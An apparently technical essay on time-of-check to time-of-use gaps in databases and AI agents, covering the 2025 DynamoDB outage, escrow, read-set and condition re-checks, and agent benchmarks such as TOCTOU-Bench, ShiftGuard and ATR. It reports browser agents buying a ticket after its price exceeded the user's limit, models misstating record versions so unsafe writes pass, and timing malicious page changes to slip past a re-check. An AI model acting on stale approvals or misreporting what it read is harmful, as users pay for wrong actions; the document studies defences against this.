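Amazon's Aurora DSQL database can check several records at once. According to AWS, if two transactions change the same row, the first to commit succeeds and the other gets an error, after which the program should retry. This check is narrower than Kung and Robinson's because, by default, it ignores rows that one transaction has changed and the other has only read.

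Suppose the refund transaction reads the limit of 100 pounds and changes only the order. If the finance department lowers the limit to 50 in the meantime, both transactions can commit, and the 80-pound refund exceeds the new limit. The programmer can prevent this by reading the limit with `SELECT ... FOR UPDATE`, which makes the database treat that row as if the transaction had changed it.

The drawback is that simultaneous refunds then conflict. If ten agents issue refunds for ten different orders at once, only one can commit and the other nine have to retry. In the worst case, where they all retry together every time, the ten refunds take 55 attempts (10 + 9 + ... + 1). With Spanner's shared locks, all ten could read the limit at once and none would have to retry.

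### The gap that remains

Many re-checks do not use a conditional write. The agent reads the order again, finds that nobody has refunded it, and sends the payment as a separate request. This leaves less time between the check and the payment, but someone else can still refund the order in that time.

Suppose two seconds pass between the new check and the payment, and invalidating changes arrive at random, six an hour on average. That is a lot for a single order, though not for the stock of a popular product. The chance that one falls within the two seconds is about

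6 ÷ 3,600 × 2 ≈ 0.0033,

or 0.33%. Without the re-check, an action approved overnight would face an average of 96 such changes in 16 hours, so at least one would be almost certain. The re-check is clearly worth having, but a business that took 1,000 such actions a day would still get about three of them wrong.

The calculation applies only to accidents, because an adversary can choose when to act. Borisov and colleagues defeated Dean and Hu's repeated file checks this way in 2005.

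A sound re-check therefore needs a conditional write, which is in effect a very short lock. No other write can change the record between the target system's comparison and its update. Unlike an overnight lock, this lock is held by the target system, not the agent, and typically for well under a second. An agent that pauses or loses its connection cannot keep anyone waiting, and if its request arrives late, the target system checks the condition at that point.

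The agent still has to interpret a rejection correctly. Zheng and colleagues note that a request can time out after the write has gone through. If the agent then sends the refund again with the same version number, the server rejects it because the agent's own first attempt changed the version. The agent might conclude that a colleague acted first, or that no refund has happened and it should prepare a new one. It has to read the order to find out whether its first attempt succeeded.

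### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

The Amazon outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began in a system that used both locks and transactions. Both worked, but the system ran a separate check too early.

Customers' programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. The lookup directs them to one of many load balancers, which spread requests over the servers behind them. The set of load balancers changes constantly as Amazon adds capacity or equipment fails, so AWS updates the directory automatically. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. Three programs called Enactors then apply the plans through Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so updates can continue if one group fails.

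DynamoDB has several names, called endpoints, for different kinds of customer. An Enactor checks once that a plan is new enough, then updates the endpoints one at a time, each in its own Route 53 transaction.

Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a machine-made transcript of a talk by Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team, describes the locks in more detail. Each endpoint has its own lock, a directory entry that contains the holder's name and an expiry time. Every update first deletes that entry, specifying the exact contents the Enactor expects, and then recreates it. Route 53 carries out either the whole update or none of it. The lock is itself a conditional write, because if another Enactor has taken it, the deletion fails and no address changes.

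The fault then developed as follows. The plan numbers are illustrative ones from Howard's talk.

1. One Enactor checked that plan 110 was newer than the last one applied, and began to apply it.
2. At several endpoints it had to wait because another Enactor held the lock. Normally the Enactors would share these delays fairly evenly, but this one failed several times in a row and fell behind.
3. The Planner went on producing plans. A second Enactor applied plan 145 to every endpoint, then started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
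4. The slow Enactor reached the main endpoint, got the lock and replaced plan 145 with plan 110.
5. The clean-up deleted plan 110 because it was so old. The main endpoint now had no addresses at all.

The locks prevented two Enactors from changing an endpoint at the same time. But they did not ensure that the Enactor holding the lock had a current plan, and its age check became increasingly out of date while it waited for them. A railway interlocking avoids relying on an outdated check by locking the points before it proves their position. If the slow Enactor had compared the plans after getting the lock, it would have found plan 145 in place and could have stopped. No other Enactor could have made that comparison out of date before the write, since every update fails if the lock has changed hands. The plan numbers could have worked like fencing tokens.

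The clean-up also relied on an outdated assumption, that such an old plan could no longer be in use. If it had deleted plan 110 only on condition that no endpoint was using it, DynamoDB would have run on old addresses for a while. According to Howard, the designers had allowed for an older plan being applied briefly, but not one this old.

The next plan would normally have repaired the damage. But each update also saves the plan it replaces, in the same all-or-nothing transaction, so that engineers can return to it. The plan to be saved no longer existed, so every update failed and engineers had to step in. They traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes. After they restored the records, customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded the old DNS answers. EC2's expired leases then disrupted part of Amazon's cloud for much longer.

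AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the fault. Howard says the fix was in place in every region by 28 October. The team also built a mathematical model of the system, which showed that the original design had been correct. The program had drifted from that design in small details over the years. Howard said ordinary tests might run a million times without producing this sequence of events.

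### Re-checks between an agent's tool calls

An Enactor fell behind because it had to wait for locks, but an agent is slow even when nothing goes wrong, since a language model usually has to run between the check and the action. There is still little research on this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on it.

Lilienthal and Hong wrote the earlier of the two, in 2025, and built a test called TOCTOU-Bench, after the initials of "time-of-check to time-of-use". They started from 97 simulated tasks involving banking, messaging, travel and office work. They removed the tasks meant to test malicious instructions and those that need only one tool call, which left 66. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, they then tried three defences:

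- **Rewriting the request.** A model rewords the user's instructions to discourage plans that check something first and act on it later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the tools.** GPT-4o decides in advance which pairs of tools form a risky check and action, and a program stops the agent when such a pair comes up. It detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference solutions but only 14% in the agent's own plans.
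- **Fusing the tools.** A program combines a risky pair into one tool, so that the model does not run between the two calls. In the messaging tasks, the average time between them fell from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. In a set of 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, which is too small to prove much. The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the 55 vulnerable plans, which are 83% of the total. It may count only what the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is about eight. If so, both percentages leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

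Fusing the tools had the clearest effect. Across the combined test, the gap shrank from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. At six invalidating changes an hour, this would cut the chance of an accident from about 0.3% to about 0.013%. A fused tool still makes one call after the other, so somebody else can change the record in between unless the service itself combines the calls. Lilienthal and Hong nevertheless describe the fused tools as atomic, meaning that nothing can happen between the two calls. Fusing also prevents the model from reacting to what the first call finds. If the order has already been refunded, the fused tool will stop only if a programmer has programmed it to.

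### Web pages that change while an agent plans

Browser agents, which operate websites on a user's behalf, have a longer gap. An agent reads the page, spends perhaps ten seconds choosing its next action, and then clicks on a page that may have changed. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they built and five real websites, including eBay, Amazon and Google Sheets. The page changes moved or covered things an agent might click, altered information such as a price, or let a login code or similar step expire.

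The ten agents failed 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and test. All ten failed every test in which information changed or a step expired. In one test, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost 600 dollars or less. The price rose from 500 to 700 while the agent was planning, and the agent bought the ticket anyway. Three agents passed all five tests in which the layout changed. They choose a button by its identity in the page's underlying code, so if the button disappears, the click usually fails. The other seven click a position on the screen, regardless of what is there by then.

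The agents would not necessarily fail nine times out of ten in ordinary use, because Jiang and colleagues designed their own pages to change while the agents were planning. Some of the failures on real websites were also mild, such as reporting a share price a few seconds out of date.

They then added a re-check to one of the agents. While the model plans, the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and layout. Just before the agent acts, a program checks this record and, if it finds a relevant change, cancels the action and alerts the user. In ten runs of each of the 14 tests, the number of tests with at least one failure fell from 14 to zero. Merely warning the model in its instructions that pages can change made no measurable difference. The re-check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, while the model took 5 to 15 seconds.

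The re-check left a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click, down from roughly ten seconds. Jiang and colleagues tested two ways of timing a malicious change to fall within this gap, which succeeded in 2 and 3 out of 1,000 attempts. The gap is hard to hit because the adversary cannot tell exactly when the model will finish planning. A popular malicious website could still succeed occasionally because many agents would visit it.

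False alarms may be a bigger problem in practice. Many pages change constantly as advertisements refresh, and although the program ignores purely cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour, it may still stop the agent unnecessarily. The main test could not measure how serious this problem is, because every page in it changed in a way that mattered. A program that cancelled every action would also have had zero failures.

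Jiang and colleagues also considered having a model judge the result after each action. This could catch mistakes that the re-check missed, but only after the ticket had been bought, and it would require another run of the model at every step.

To close the gap completely, browsers would need a new feature, and Jiang and colleagues suggest two possibilities. The browser could lock the part of the page that the agent is about to use, freezing it briefly. Or the agent could send its click as a conditional write, which the browser would carry out only if a stated condition, such as the button's identity and position, still held. Either feature would protect only the page, which is a copy of information on the seller's server. If the seller raised the price before the page refreshed, neither feature would detect the change, and only the seller's system could reject the order because the ticket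 now cost more than 600 dollars.

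## What the re-check should compare

The mistakes a program makes when it re-checks an action depend on what it compares. Comparing too much may stop an agent because a clerk has corrected a name, while comparing too little may let it pay a customer who already has the money.

### Four tests, from coarse to fine

In the refund example, the agent has read two records, the order and the refund limit, and wants to pay 80 pounds. Just before it pays, a program could test whether:

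1. anything in the shop's systems has changed, using one counter that goes up with every write;
2. the order, which the agent is about to update, has a new version;
3. anything in the agent's read set (the order or the limit) has a new version;
4. the safety conditions still hold, such as "the order's status is not 'refunded'" and "80 is no more than the limit".

| Change while the agent waits | Any change | Order's version | Read set | Safety conditions |
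|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk edits another order | Stops needlessly | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| A clerk corrects the name on this order | Stops needlessly | Stops needlessly | Stops needlessly | Pays |
| The limit falls to 90 | Stops needlessly | Pays | Stops needlessly | Pays |
| The limit falls to 50 | Stops | Pays wrongly | Stops | Stops |
| A colleague refunds the order | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
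| A clerk notes on the order that the card company has returned the money | Stops | Stops | Stops | Pays wrongly |

In the last row, the people who wrote the conditions hadn't thought of card disputes. The order's status is still not "refunded", so the customer gets the money twice.

The any-change test allows no wrong payments here, but it would allow few payments at all. If the shop's staff change one record a minute, about 960 changes happen during a 16-hour wait. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), a design for organisations that use agents, avoids this problem by letting an agent act on an old snapshot of the system if the facts that govern the action are still current. If one of those facts differs, the agent may not act, even if the overall number matches.

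Testing only the order's version causes both kinds of mistake. It can also stop an agent because of a change the agent itself made. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five language models a task with two updates to one support ticket. A person approved both updates when the ticket was at version 7, and all five models sent them together. The first update created version 8, so the check refused the second.

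According to *Global Coherence* (2026), the read-set test guarantees the same result as if the agents had acted one at a time, provided that every agent records everything its action depended on, every write raises the version of what it changes, and the check and the write happen in one step. With this test, nobody has to work out in advance which facts matter.

The trouble is that agents read a lot. *CoAgent* (2026) notes that most changes to what an agent has read do not affect its plan, as when another program adds a line to a log file that the agent scanned. If an agent reads 200 records, and each independently has a 1% chance of changing during the gap, the chance that at least one changes is

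1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 87%.

### Two doctors go off call

Suppose a hospital must always have at least one doctor on call, and Alice and Bob are both on call. Ports and Grittner (2012), in *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL*, use this example to show what a check on a single record can miss:

1. Alice's program counts the doctors on call and finds two.
2. Bob's program also counts two.
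3. Alice's program takes Alice off call.
4. Bob's program takes Bob off call.

Now nobody is on call. If the programs had run one after the other, the second would have counted only one doctor on call and stopped. Database specialists call this write skew, where two transactions read the same data, change different parts of it, and together break a rule that neither would have broken alone.

If each program checks only the version of the record it changes, both checks would pass, because no other program has changed that record. A read-set check, which covers every record a program has read, would stop Bob's program because Alice's record changed after the program read it. Testing the condition again works only if the database also prevents the other doctor's record from changing between the test and the write.

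Agents that share a budget can produce write skew. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives an example in which a team has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day. Two agents each transfer one credit from a different account. Each transfer is within the budget when the program checks it, but together they bring the total to 11.

A programmer who spots such a pair can lock the records involved, or make both transactions update a dummy record so that they conflict. Ports and Grittner argue that this is hard to keep up. They developed PostgreSQL's automatic protection partly for the Wisconsin court system, which had hundreds of tables and more than 20 full-time programmers writing new queries, so checking how every query might interact with every other was not feasible. In their benchmarks, the automatic protection reduced performance by less than 7% compared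 with the weaker mode that allows write skew.

Even so, many businesses use weaker protection. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) says that few customers of Amazon's Aurora databases choose the strictest mode for production. DSQL's designers accepted write skew in return for fewer aborted transactions.

An agent that only reads data can also pass on an outdated decision. In a pilot test in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026), one agent wrote a support ticket and then revised it, while another read the original version and passed its assessment to a third. The database checked only transactions that wrote something, so it did not check the assessing agent. This happened in 3% of the sessions. The agent that finally acts would catch this only if its own check also covered the data the assessing agent had read.

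### A value that changes and changes back

If the refund limit falls from 100 pounds to 50 at six o'clock and returns to 100 at eight, the agent can safely pay the refund at nine. The condition test allows this, but a version counter would have gone up twice, so a test that compares it would stop the refund needlessly. If the version is instead a hash of the record's contents, it matches again and the refund goes ahead.

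Sometimes the history matters, though. Suppose a colleague refunds the order at six. At seven the customer chooses a replacement instead, so the colleague cancels the refund and changes the order's status back to "not refunded". At nine the agent finds the same status it read at five, and pays a customer who already has a replacement. A counter would catch this, and so would a condition about the past, such as "nobody has ever recorded a refund or replacement for this order".

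A permission can have the same problem if an agent can use it twice. Santos-Grueiro's design gives each permission a single-use number, which the target system stores when it carries out the action. The agent then cannot use the permission again, even if the record later returns to an earlier version number.

### ShiftGuard's paired changes

Zheng and colleagues measured how often different checks make each kind of mistake. Their benchmark, ShiftGuard, covers sixteen operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and granting someone access. Each operation has written safety conditions, a set of harmful changes that break a condition, and matching harmless changes that do not.

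The main test ran the operations on a PostgreSQL database with a script in place of the agent. A second program was timed to make its change between the check and the write, or between the agent's reading and the write if the method checked and wrote in one step. Each method was tested on 1,600 harmful changes, 1,600 harmless ones and 320 attempts with no change.

| Method | Harmful changes that led to an unsafe write | Harmless changes that stopped the action | Median time |
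|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 100% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Check the conditions, then write separately | 100% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Test a global counter during the write | 0% | 100% | 0.13 ms |
| Test the record's version during the write | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Test the conditions during the write | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Lock the record, check the conditions, then write | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |
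| Use PostgreSQL's strictest transaction mode | 0% | 0% | 0.68 ms |

Zheng and colleagues report that separate checking led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of attempts (1,600 of 3,520). They forced every change into the gap between the check and the write, so this figure does not measure how often unsafe writes would happen by chance. When up to 16 programs made changes at random times, the rate was at most 0.2%.

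The 80% also depends on the design of the test, in which 80% of the harmless changes altered the record itself and the rest affected only a separate monitoring table. In the random-timing test with 16 programs and a thinking time of 0.3 seconds, the version check needlessly stopped 4.8% of all attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were. At 70%, 77.8% of attempts ended safely and successfully with the condition check, compared with 33.5% with the version check and 3.5% with the global counter.

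Checking the conditions took 0.09 milliseconds longer than checking the version. That difference is negligible when an agent's model takes several seconds to run, so speed is no reason to prefer a version check. The record lock was slower than both, but it completed more attempts safely than the condition check (89.8% against 74.4% of all attempts in the main test) because the other program often had to wait until the action was over.

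A version check also depends on who supplies the version number. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,456 proposed actions from three small language models, which had to state the version they had read. Suppose a model reads version 17 but writes 18 in its proposal. If a harmful change then creates version 18, the numbers match and the action goes through. Such errors let unsafe writes through in 4.9% of cases. One model, Phi-4-mini, misstated the version in 43.7% of its proposals and had a failure rate of 14.7%. When the software around the model recorded the version instead, no unsafe writes got through.

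### Hazards that nobody wrote down

The condition check's perfect score covers only the conditions that Zheng and colleagues had written. They also tried five hazards outside those conditions, with 20 trials of each:

- Another job starts using a file that the agent is about to delete.
- An approval expires before the agent grants access.
- Someone promotes a newer snapshot of the data.
- Another replacement of the same password or key is already under way.
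- Other jobs use up the spare computing capacity.

The condition check let all five through every time. The version check and the global counter stopped the three that changed the record itself, but missed the new use of the file and the lack of capacity, which appeared in other tables. The global counter did not count writes to those tables.

Zheng and colleagues deliberately left conditions out of the check, with uneven effects. Without the permission condition, the check missed every change of permission. Without the data-integrity condition, it missed nothing, because the test for duplicate actions happened to catch the same cases. When they removed the duplicate test as well, a quarter of the actions that had already partly succeeded got through. A developer who removed only the integrity condition and saw no failures might therefore wrongly conclude that it was useless.

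They then tried to fix the file-deletion case. Adding "no other job uses this file" to the conditions worked if the other job had already finished registering its use. If the registration was still under way when the deletion began, the database could check the condition against an earlier snapshot, and all 100 deletions in that test were unsafe. The unsafe deletions stopped only when both programs had to lock the file's record before checking or changing anything. The lock added about 0.2 milliseconds.

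The wording of a refusal affects whether the agent retries. In another test, every retry would have been unsafe. Models retried 48.2% of the time when the message gave them a possibly outdated copy of the record and said only that the version had changed. They retried 26.6% of the time when it gave them the current record instead, 5.2% when it also said that a condition had failed, and 1.6% when it named the condition. These were small models that ran locally, so stronger ones might retry less often.

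### ATR and the refund

ShiftGuard's condition check either allows an action or stops it. ATR, the prototype that Lyu and colleagues built around the refund example, has four possible outcomes:

- **Keep.** The limit falls to 90, and the agent pays as planned.
- **Refresh.** The customer's name changes, so the program updates the name and the agent pays.
- **Replan.** A corrected record shows that the goods were not defective. The refund is no longer justified, but the agent may find another way to settle the complaint.
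- **Block.** The limit falls to 50 or a colleague pays first, so the refund must not go ahead.

If several changes happen, the most severe outcome applies. ATR also blocks the action if it cannot evaluate a critical condition.

ATR keeps a reverse index of the decisions and conditions that depend on each fact, so it can find the affected conditions quickly. If the refund limit changes, the program looks up "refund limit", finds "80 is no more than the limit" and tests only that. When the agent had read 4,093 records, this took 9.3 microseconds, while going through everything took 2.6 milliseconds. Just before the action, ATR compares the versions of all the necessary facts again, in case it missed a notice of a change.

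Lyu and colleagues ran 210,000 tests with no wrong outcomes, but these repeated only 15 cases, five changes in each of three scenarios. A program that replanned after every version change also made no wrong payments, but it needlessly replanned all 84,000 runs with harmless changes. The developers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers, so the perfect score shows that ATR applied its rules correctly, not that the rules would be complete in a real shop.

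They also prove that an action cannot go through with a critical condition false, under five assumptions:

1. ATR has recorded every fact that could affect the action.
2. The test for each condition is correct.
3. Any change that could affect a condition also changes the version.
4. The version that ATR sends to the target system is the one it actually tested.
5. The target system acts only if every version it receives still matches.

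The first assumption is probably the hardest to meet. When Lyu and colleagues randomly removed the only link between a critical fact and the action in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe trials, 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of the unsafe actions went through, respectively. No other condition caught these mistakes.

### Conditions held in another system

The proof covers only facts that the target system can check as it acts, and the shop's database cannot check a refund limit held in a separate policy service. Lyu and colleagues created this case by lowering the limit after ATR's last test. When the final step checked only the order, all 100 refunds went through. When it also checked the policy's version, it rejected all 100, but this required the order and the policy to be in the same database.

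Santos-Grueiro kept the approval and the ticket in separate services, then withdrew the approval while the ticket stayed at version 7. Checking the ticket's version always let the action through. Rereading both services before acting caught a withdrawal made before the reread but missed one made after it. ShiftGuard produced the same failure when a separate service held the permission, with 320 of 3,520 attempts leading to unsafe writes.

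He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, list four ways to keep an outside condition true until the action takes effect. For the refund limit, they would work as follows:

- The shop moves the limit into the same database as the order, so that one transaction can protect both.
- The policy service reserves the limit for this refund and promises not to lower it until the payment has either happened or become impossible.
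- The policy service takes part in a two-phase commit with the order database.
- The policy service guarantees the limit until a stated time, and the shop can prove that the payment will finish before then.

The last option has the same weakness as a lease, because ordinary software rarely has reliable clocks and a firm limit on how long a payment can take.

A reservation is more practical, but someone has to decide when it ends. In He and Yu's design, a reservation does not expire just because no reply has arrived, so a lost message could keep the limit frozen indefinitely, as in two-phase commit. Santos-Grueiro's reservations expire, but if a manager withdraws an approval two seconds into a ten-second reservation, the agent can still act for the remaining eight seconds.

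For a budget, the service can check the balance and reserve the money in one step. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) requires that reserved and spent money together never exceed the budget. In the team with 9 of 10 credits spent, the service would reserve the last credit for the first agent and refuse the second.

Outside conditions also make it easy to compare the wrong thing. In one of He and Yu's examples, a purchasing agent relies on a supplier's certificate, and the issuer replaces the certificate before the order goes out. The old file is unchanged, so its hash still matches. The program has to check instead which certificate the issuer currently recognises.

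Checking several conditions one by one can fail too. Suppose a company may owe a supplier at most 100 pounds, already owes 20, and wants to order goods for 60. If the debt rises to 35, the order still fits, because 95 is less than 100. If the limit falls to 80 instead, the order just fits. If both happen, the order would bring the debt to 95 pounds, above the limit of 80. He and Yu therefore require a program to test all the current values together, while none of them can change.

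The re-check should also confirm that the same approval is both valid and for the current version. In an example from Santos-Grueiro, approval 3 covers version 7 of a ticket, and approval 4 covers version 8. Someone withdraws approval 4 while the ticket is at version 8. A test for any valid approval passes because of approval 3, and a separate test for any approval of the current version passes because of approval 4, although no valid approval covers version 8.

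### Missed conditions and needless stops

He and Yu distinguish two standards for a re-check. Their strict standard, cognitive serializability, requires every value the agent used to be unchanged when the action takes effect. Their compatible standard allows values to change if the action still meets all current conditions.

The strict standard protects the agent's reasoning as well as the result. Suppose the agent chose a refund because the shop had no replacement in stock, and a delivery arrives while the agent waits. The refund is still allowed, but the agent might now choose to send a replacement. The strict standard would make the agent decide again if it had looked at the stock when it chose the refund.

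In He and Yu's simulation, outside facts changed for 20% of transactions. The strict standard allowed 80.1% of all transactions, and the compatible standard allowed 92.8%. The checks and locks added 3.22 milliseconds on average, compared with about 1.4 seconds for the simulated agents' reasoning.

He and Yu report no invalid actions, but one of their results casts doubt on this. They count an order for 60 as correctly accepted with 45 already committed and a limit of 80, because 60 + 45 ≤ 80, but the sum is 105. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but if the prototype really accepted the order, either the condition or the program was wrong.

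Whether needless stops or missed harmful changes matter more depends on the action. Suppose an agent prepares 1,000 refunds, and by execution some of the information it read has changed in 200 cases, 10 of them harmfully. A read-set check stops all 200. If a manager spends five minutes on each of the 190 needless stops, that takes nearly 16 hours. If the shop's written conditions cover nine of the ten harmful changes, a condition check avoids the needless stops but lets through one wrong payment of 80 pounds. Most shops would probably accept that, but a hospital deleting medical records should not accept one wrong deletion.

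For some approvals, the re-check should require the exact version that was approved. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a design for agents that write software, cancels a person's approval whenever the code changes. The reviewer approved the earlier text, and even a one-character edit can change what a program does.

Developers can also list the changes they know to be harmless and stop the action after any other change to what the agent read. If they leave a harmless change off the list, the result is usually a needless stop instead of a wrong payment. ATR partly works this way, since it replans or blocks the action when a fact changes and no precise test covers it. In the card-dispute case, an unfamiliar note on the order would stop the refund.

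### Who writes the conditions

The agent should not have final control over its own conditions, because an error in the model's interpretation of the task may also lead it to omit the condition that would reveal the error. Lyu and colleagues treat any condition from a model as untrusted until someone turns it into a test that a program can run. He and Yu keep the required conditions in a registry outside the agent's control. The agent can add conditions but cannot remove or weaken any.

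In Peng and Wu's division of work, policy staff write rules such as "a refund must not exceed the limit", while database operators supply trustworthy values for the rules and make sure that nothing relevant changes between the test and the action. The finance department can then change its rule without rewriting the payment software. But both groups still have to notice that a fact such as the spare capacity in ShiftGuard matters.

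Developers of real products have missed such facts. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 security faults that had since been fixed in three agent products. In five, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. In one of these, a user approved a command to run a script, and someone then rewrote the script. The agent still ran it because the command was the same and the approval didn't cover the script's contents.

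Some facts never reach the program. He and Yu prove that if two situations look identical to a check, and an action is right in one and wrong in the other, the check must either risk allowing the action when it is wrong or never allow it when it is right. For example, if a clerk promises the customer a replacement over the phone and writes nothing down, no re-check of the shop's records can stop the refund.

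## Designs that combine locking and re-checking

A shop whose agent waits overnight for a manager's approval has options besides locking every record or locking none. It can lock a small part of what the approval depends on and re-check the rest, or start without locks and add them once a conflict looks likely. It can also act immediately and repair any damage later. Engineers have built systems that do each of these, and lawyers combine locking and re-checking in company takeovers.

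### Setting aside part of a budget

Suppose the shop has a refund budget of 1,000 pounds, and the agent will pay a refund of 80 pounds from it if the manager agrees. An exclusive lock on the budget would stop all other refunds until morning. A version check would fail if anyone else paid a refund in the meantime. But the agent needs only 80 pounds, so colleagues can safely spend the other 920.

The escrow method, which O'Neil (1986) describes in *The Escrow Transactional Method*, sets aside just the amount needed. The database keeps track of the lowest and highest values the budget could end up with, depending on which open transactions succeed:

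1. The agent asks for 80 pounds, on condition that the budget cannot fall below zero. The database agrees, and the lowest value becomes 920. The highest stays at 1,000, because the manager may say no.
2. A colleague asks for 300 pounds for another customer. The lowest value falls to 620.
3. The colleague pays the 300 pounds, and the highest value falls to 700.
4. The manager approves in the morning and the agent pays. Both values are now 620.

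If the manager had refused, both values would have been 700.

The database grants a request only if every condition it has already accepted would still hold in the worst case. In one of O'Neil's examples, a warehouse has 100 items. One order reserves 50, and another reserves 20 on condition that at least 30 remain. When the first order asks for 20 more, the database refuses, because that could leave only 10. It refuses immediately instead of making the order wait, so reservations alone cannot cause a deadlock.

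O'Neil wanted to let people make decisions in the middle of a transaction. A customer on the telephone might ask what ten gross of widgets would cost. The clerk enters the order provisionally, reads out the price and delivery date, and completes or cancels it when the customer decides. Meanwhile, other clerks can sell the remaining widgets. The database writes the reservation to disk before confirming it, so it survives a crash. The saved reservation amounts to a "yes" vote in two-phase commit, but it makes only the reserved widgets unavailable to other transactions.

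Reserving for the worst case can block payments that could have gone through. Twelve agents waiting to pay 80 pounds each would reserve 960 pounds, and the database would refuse a thirteenth even if the manager was going to reject half of them. O'Neil expected this to be rare in most businesses, where stock is usually plentiful until it suddenly runs out, but named airline reservations as an exception.

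Escrow also works mainly for sums and counts, and only when the amount a program needs is known in advance. In *O|R|P|E*, Lessner, Laux and Connolly (2023) therefore choose a method for each type of data. In their wholesaler example, escrow protects the stock and locks protect customers' names, while prices stay unlocked and the database checks them at the end. For account balances, the database stores the change instead of the result. If two programs read a balance of 10 euros, and one adds 20 while the other subtracts 10, the database applies both changes and gets 20. With 4,000 transactions running at once, this mixture responded about 4.5 times as fast as a purely optimistic method.

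### Promises about any condition

Greenfield, Fekete and colleagues (2007), in *Isolation Support for Service-based Applications*, extend reservations from amounts to conditions of any kind, and give them a time limit. A program called a promise manager stands between the customers' programs and the services they use. Take an order for five pink widgets:

1. The ordering program asks for a promise that five widgets will stay available for a stated time.
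2. The promise manager checks whether it can keep this promise along with all its earlier ones, and accepts or refuses.
3. The ordering program arranges payment and delivery. Other customers can still buy widgets.
4. The ordering program buys the five widgets and gives up its promise in one step. If the purchase fails, it keeps the promise.

The promise manager also re-checks after every action. It runs each purchase inside a short transaction, tests whether it can still keep all the remaining promises, and undoes the purchase if it can't. This catches a badly written program that takes widgets promised to somebody else.

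The test has to consider the promises together. An account with 120 pounds satisfies "more than 100" and "more than 50" separately, but if the bank has promised those amounts to two different customers, the account must hold more than 150.

A promise can describe the kind of item needed instead of naming a particular one. Suppose one hotel guest asks for a room with a view and another asks for a room on the fifth floor. The hotel may set aside room 512 for the first guest, then give it to the second if another room with a view is available for the first. If the hotel had locked room 512 for the first guest, it would have had to turn the second away. Greenfield and colleagues built a prototype that handled promises about counts and named items, but it did not include this kind of swapping.

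The promise manager cannot prevent a flood in the warehouse or make a supplier deliver. Promises also expire, so a program can lose what it was promised, as with the hotel that released its room at nine o'clock. But the manager returns an error if a program tries to use an expired promise, which signals that the program must start again.

### Locking on the second attempt

Reservations are little help to a program that doesn't know what it will need. It can find out by running once without locks. Franaszek, Robinson and Thomasian (1992), in *Concurrency control for high contention environments*, studied methods of this kind for databases with many conflicts. One version works as follows:

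1. The transaction runs without locks, and the database loads the records it uses from disk into memory.
2. The database checks for conflicts at the end. If there are none, the transaction commits.
3. If there is a conflict, the transaction locks every record it used the first time, then runs again.

The locks prevent another failure, and the second run is quick because the first has already loaded the data. Thomasian (1998) explains in the survey *Concurrency Control* that a transaction may continue its first run after meeting a conflict, just to load the data. If it needs 20 records and the disk takes 10 milliseconds for each, the first run takes at least 200 milliseconds. The second might take 2, so the transaction would hold its locks for about a hundredth as long as it would have in the first run.

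Large transactions benefit most from combining locking and re-checking. According to Thomasian, the chance of failing the final check rises with the square of the transaction's size. A transaction that reads twice as many records has twice as many that could change before the check, and it takes about twice as long, so each record has more time to change. A 2% chance of failure therefore becomes roughly 8%.

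This depends on the second run using the same records as the first, as a bank transfer normally does. *ATCC* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a flight-booking agent's plans overlapped by less than 50% from one run to the next, even when the user wanted the same thing. Locks based on the first run could block flights that the agent never looks at again and leave its new choices unprotected. The second run would also be slow. Loading records into memory saves a database most of its work, but a language model still has to reason again, and the locks would last until it finished.

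### ATCC: locking partway through

ATCC adds locks during the first run, so it doesn't have to predict the second. It can do this because a transaction can protect a record it has read with either a lock or a version check at the end. Larson, Blanas and colleagues (2012), in *High-Performance Concurrency Control Mechanisms for Main-Memory Databases*, built a database in which some transactions used locks while others used checks on the same records, whereas ATCC lets one transaction use both.

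The right moment to switch from re-checking to locking depends on how agents work. The flight-booking agent took about 20 seconds on average, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for an ordinary transaction. It spent about half its queries on broad searches and about a quarter on narrowing the choice. The final booking stage accounted for 3% of the rows it used but more than 90% of its writes. Locks taken at the start would cover many flights the agent would never book, while a conflict at the booking stage would waste most of its reasoning.

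Zhou and colleagues chose the moment through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards for its decisions. Here a successful commit raises the reward, while aborts and delays lower it. Each transaction then goes through these steps:

1. It starts without locks.
2. After a batch of queries, ATCC looks at signs of the agent's progress, such as the time between queries and whether it has begun to write. It also looks at signs of conflict, such as earlier restarts and how many heavily used records the transaction has touched.
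3. ATCC looks up what to do in a table prepared from the trained model. It may leave the transaction alone, lock some or all of its records, or raise its priority.
4. Before ATCC locks a record that the transaction has already read, it checks that the record's version has not changed. If it has, the transaction restarts.
5. At the end, ATCC locks everything the transaction will change, checks the versions of any records it read without a lock, and applies the changes.

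The table matters because running the model itself takes several milliseconds. ATCC also keeps new values private until the transaction commits, so ordinary transactions can still read the old ones.

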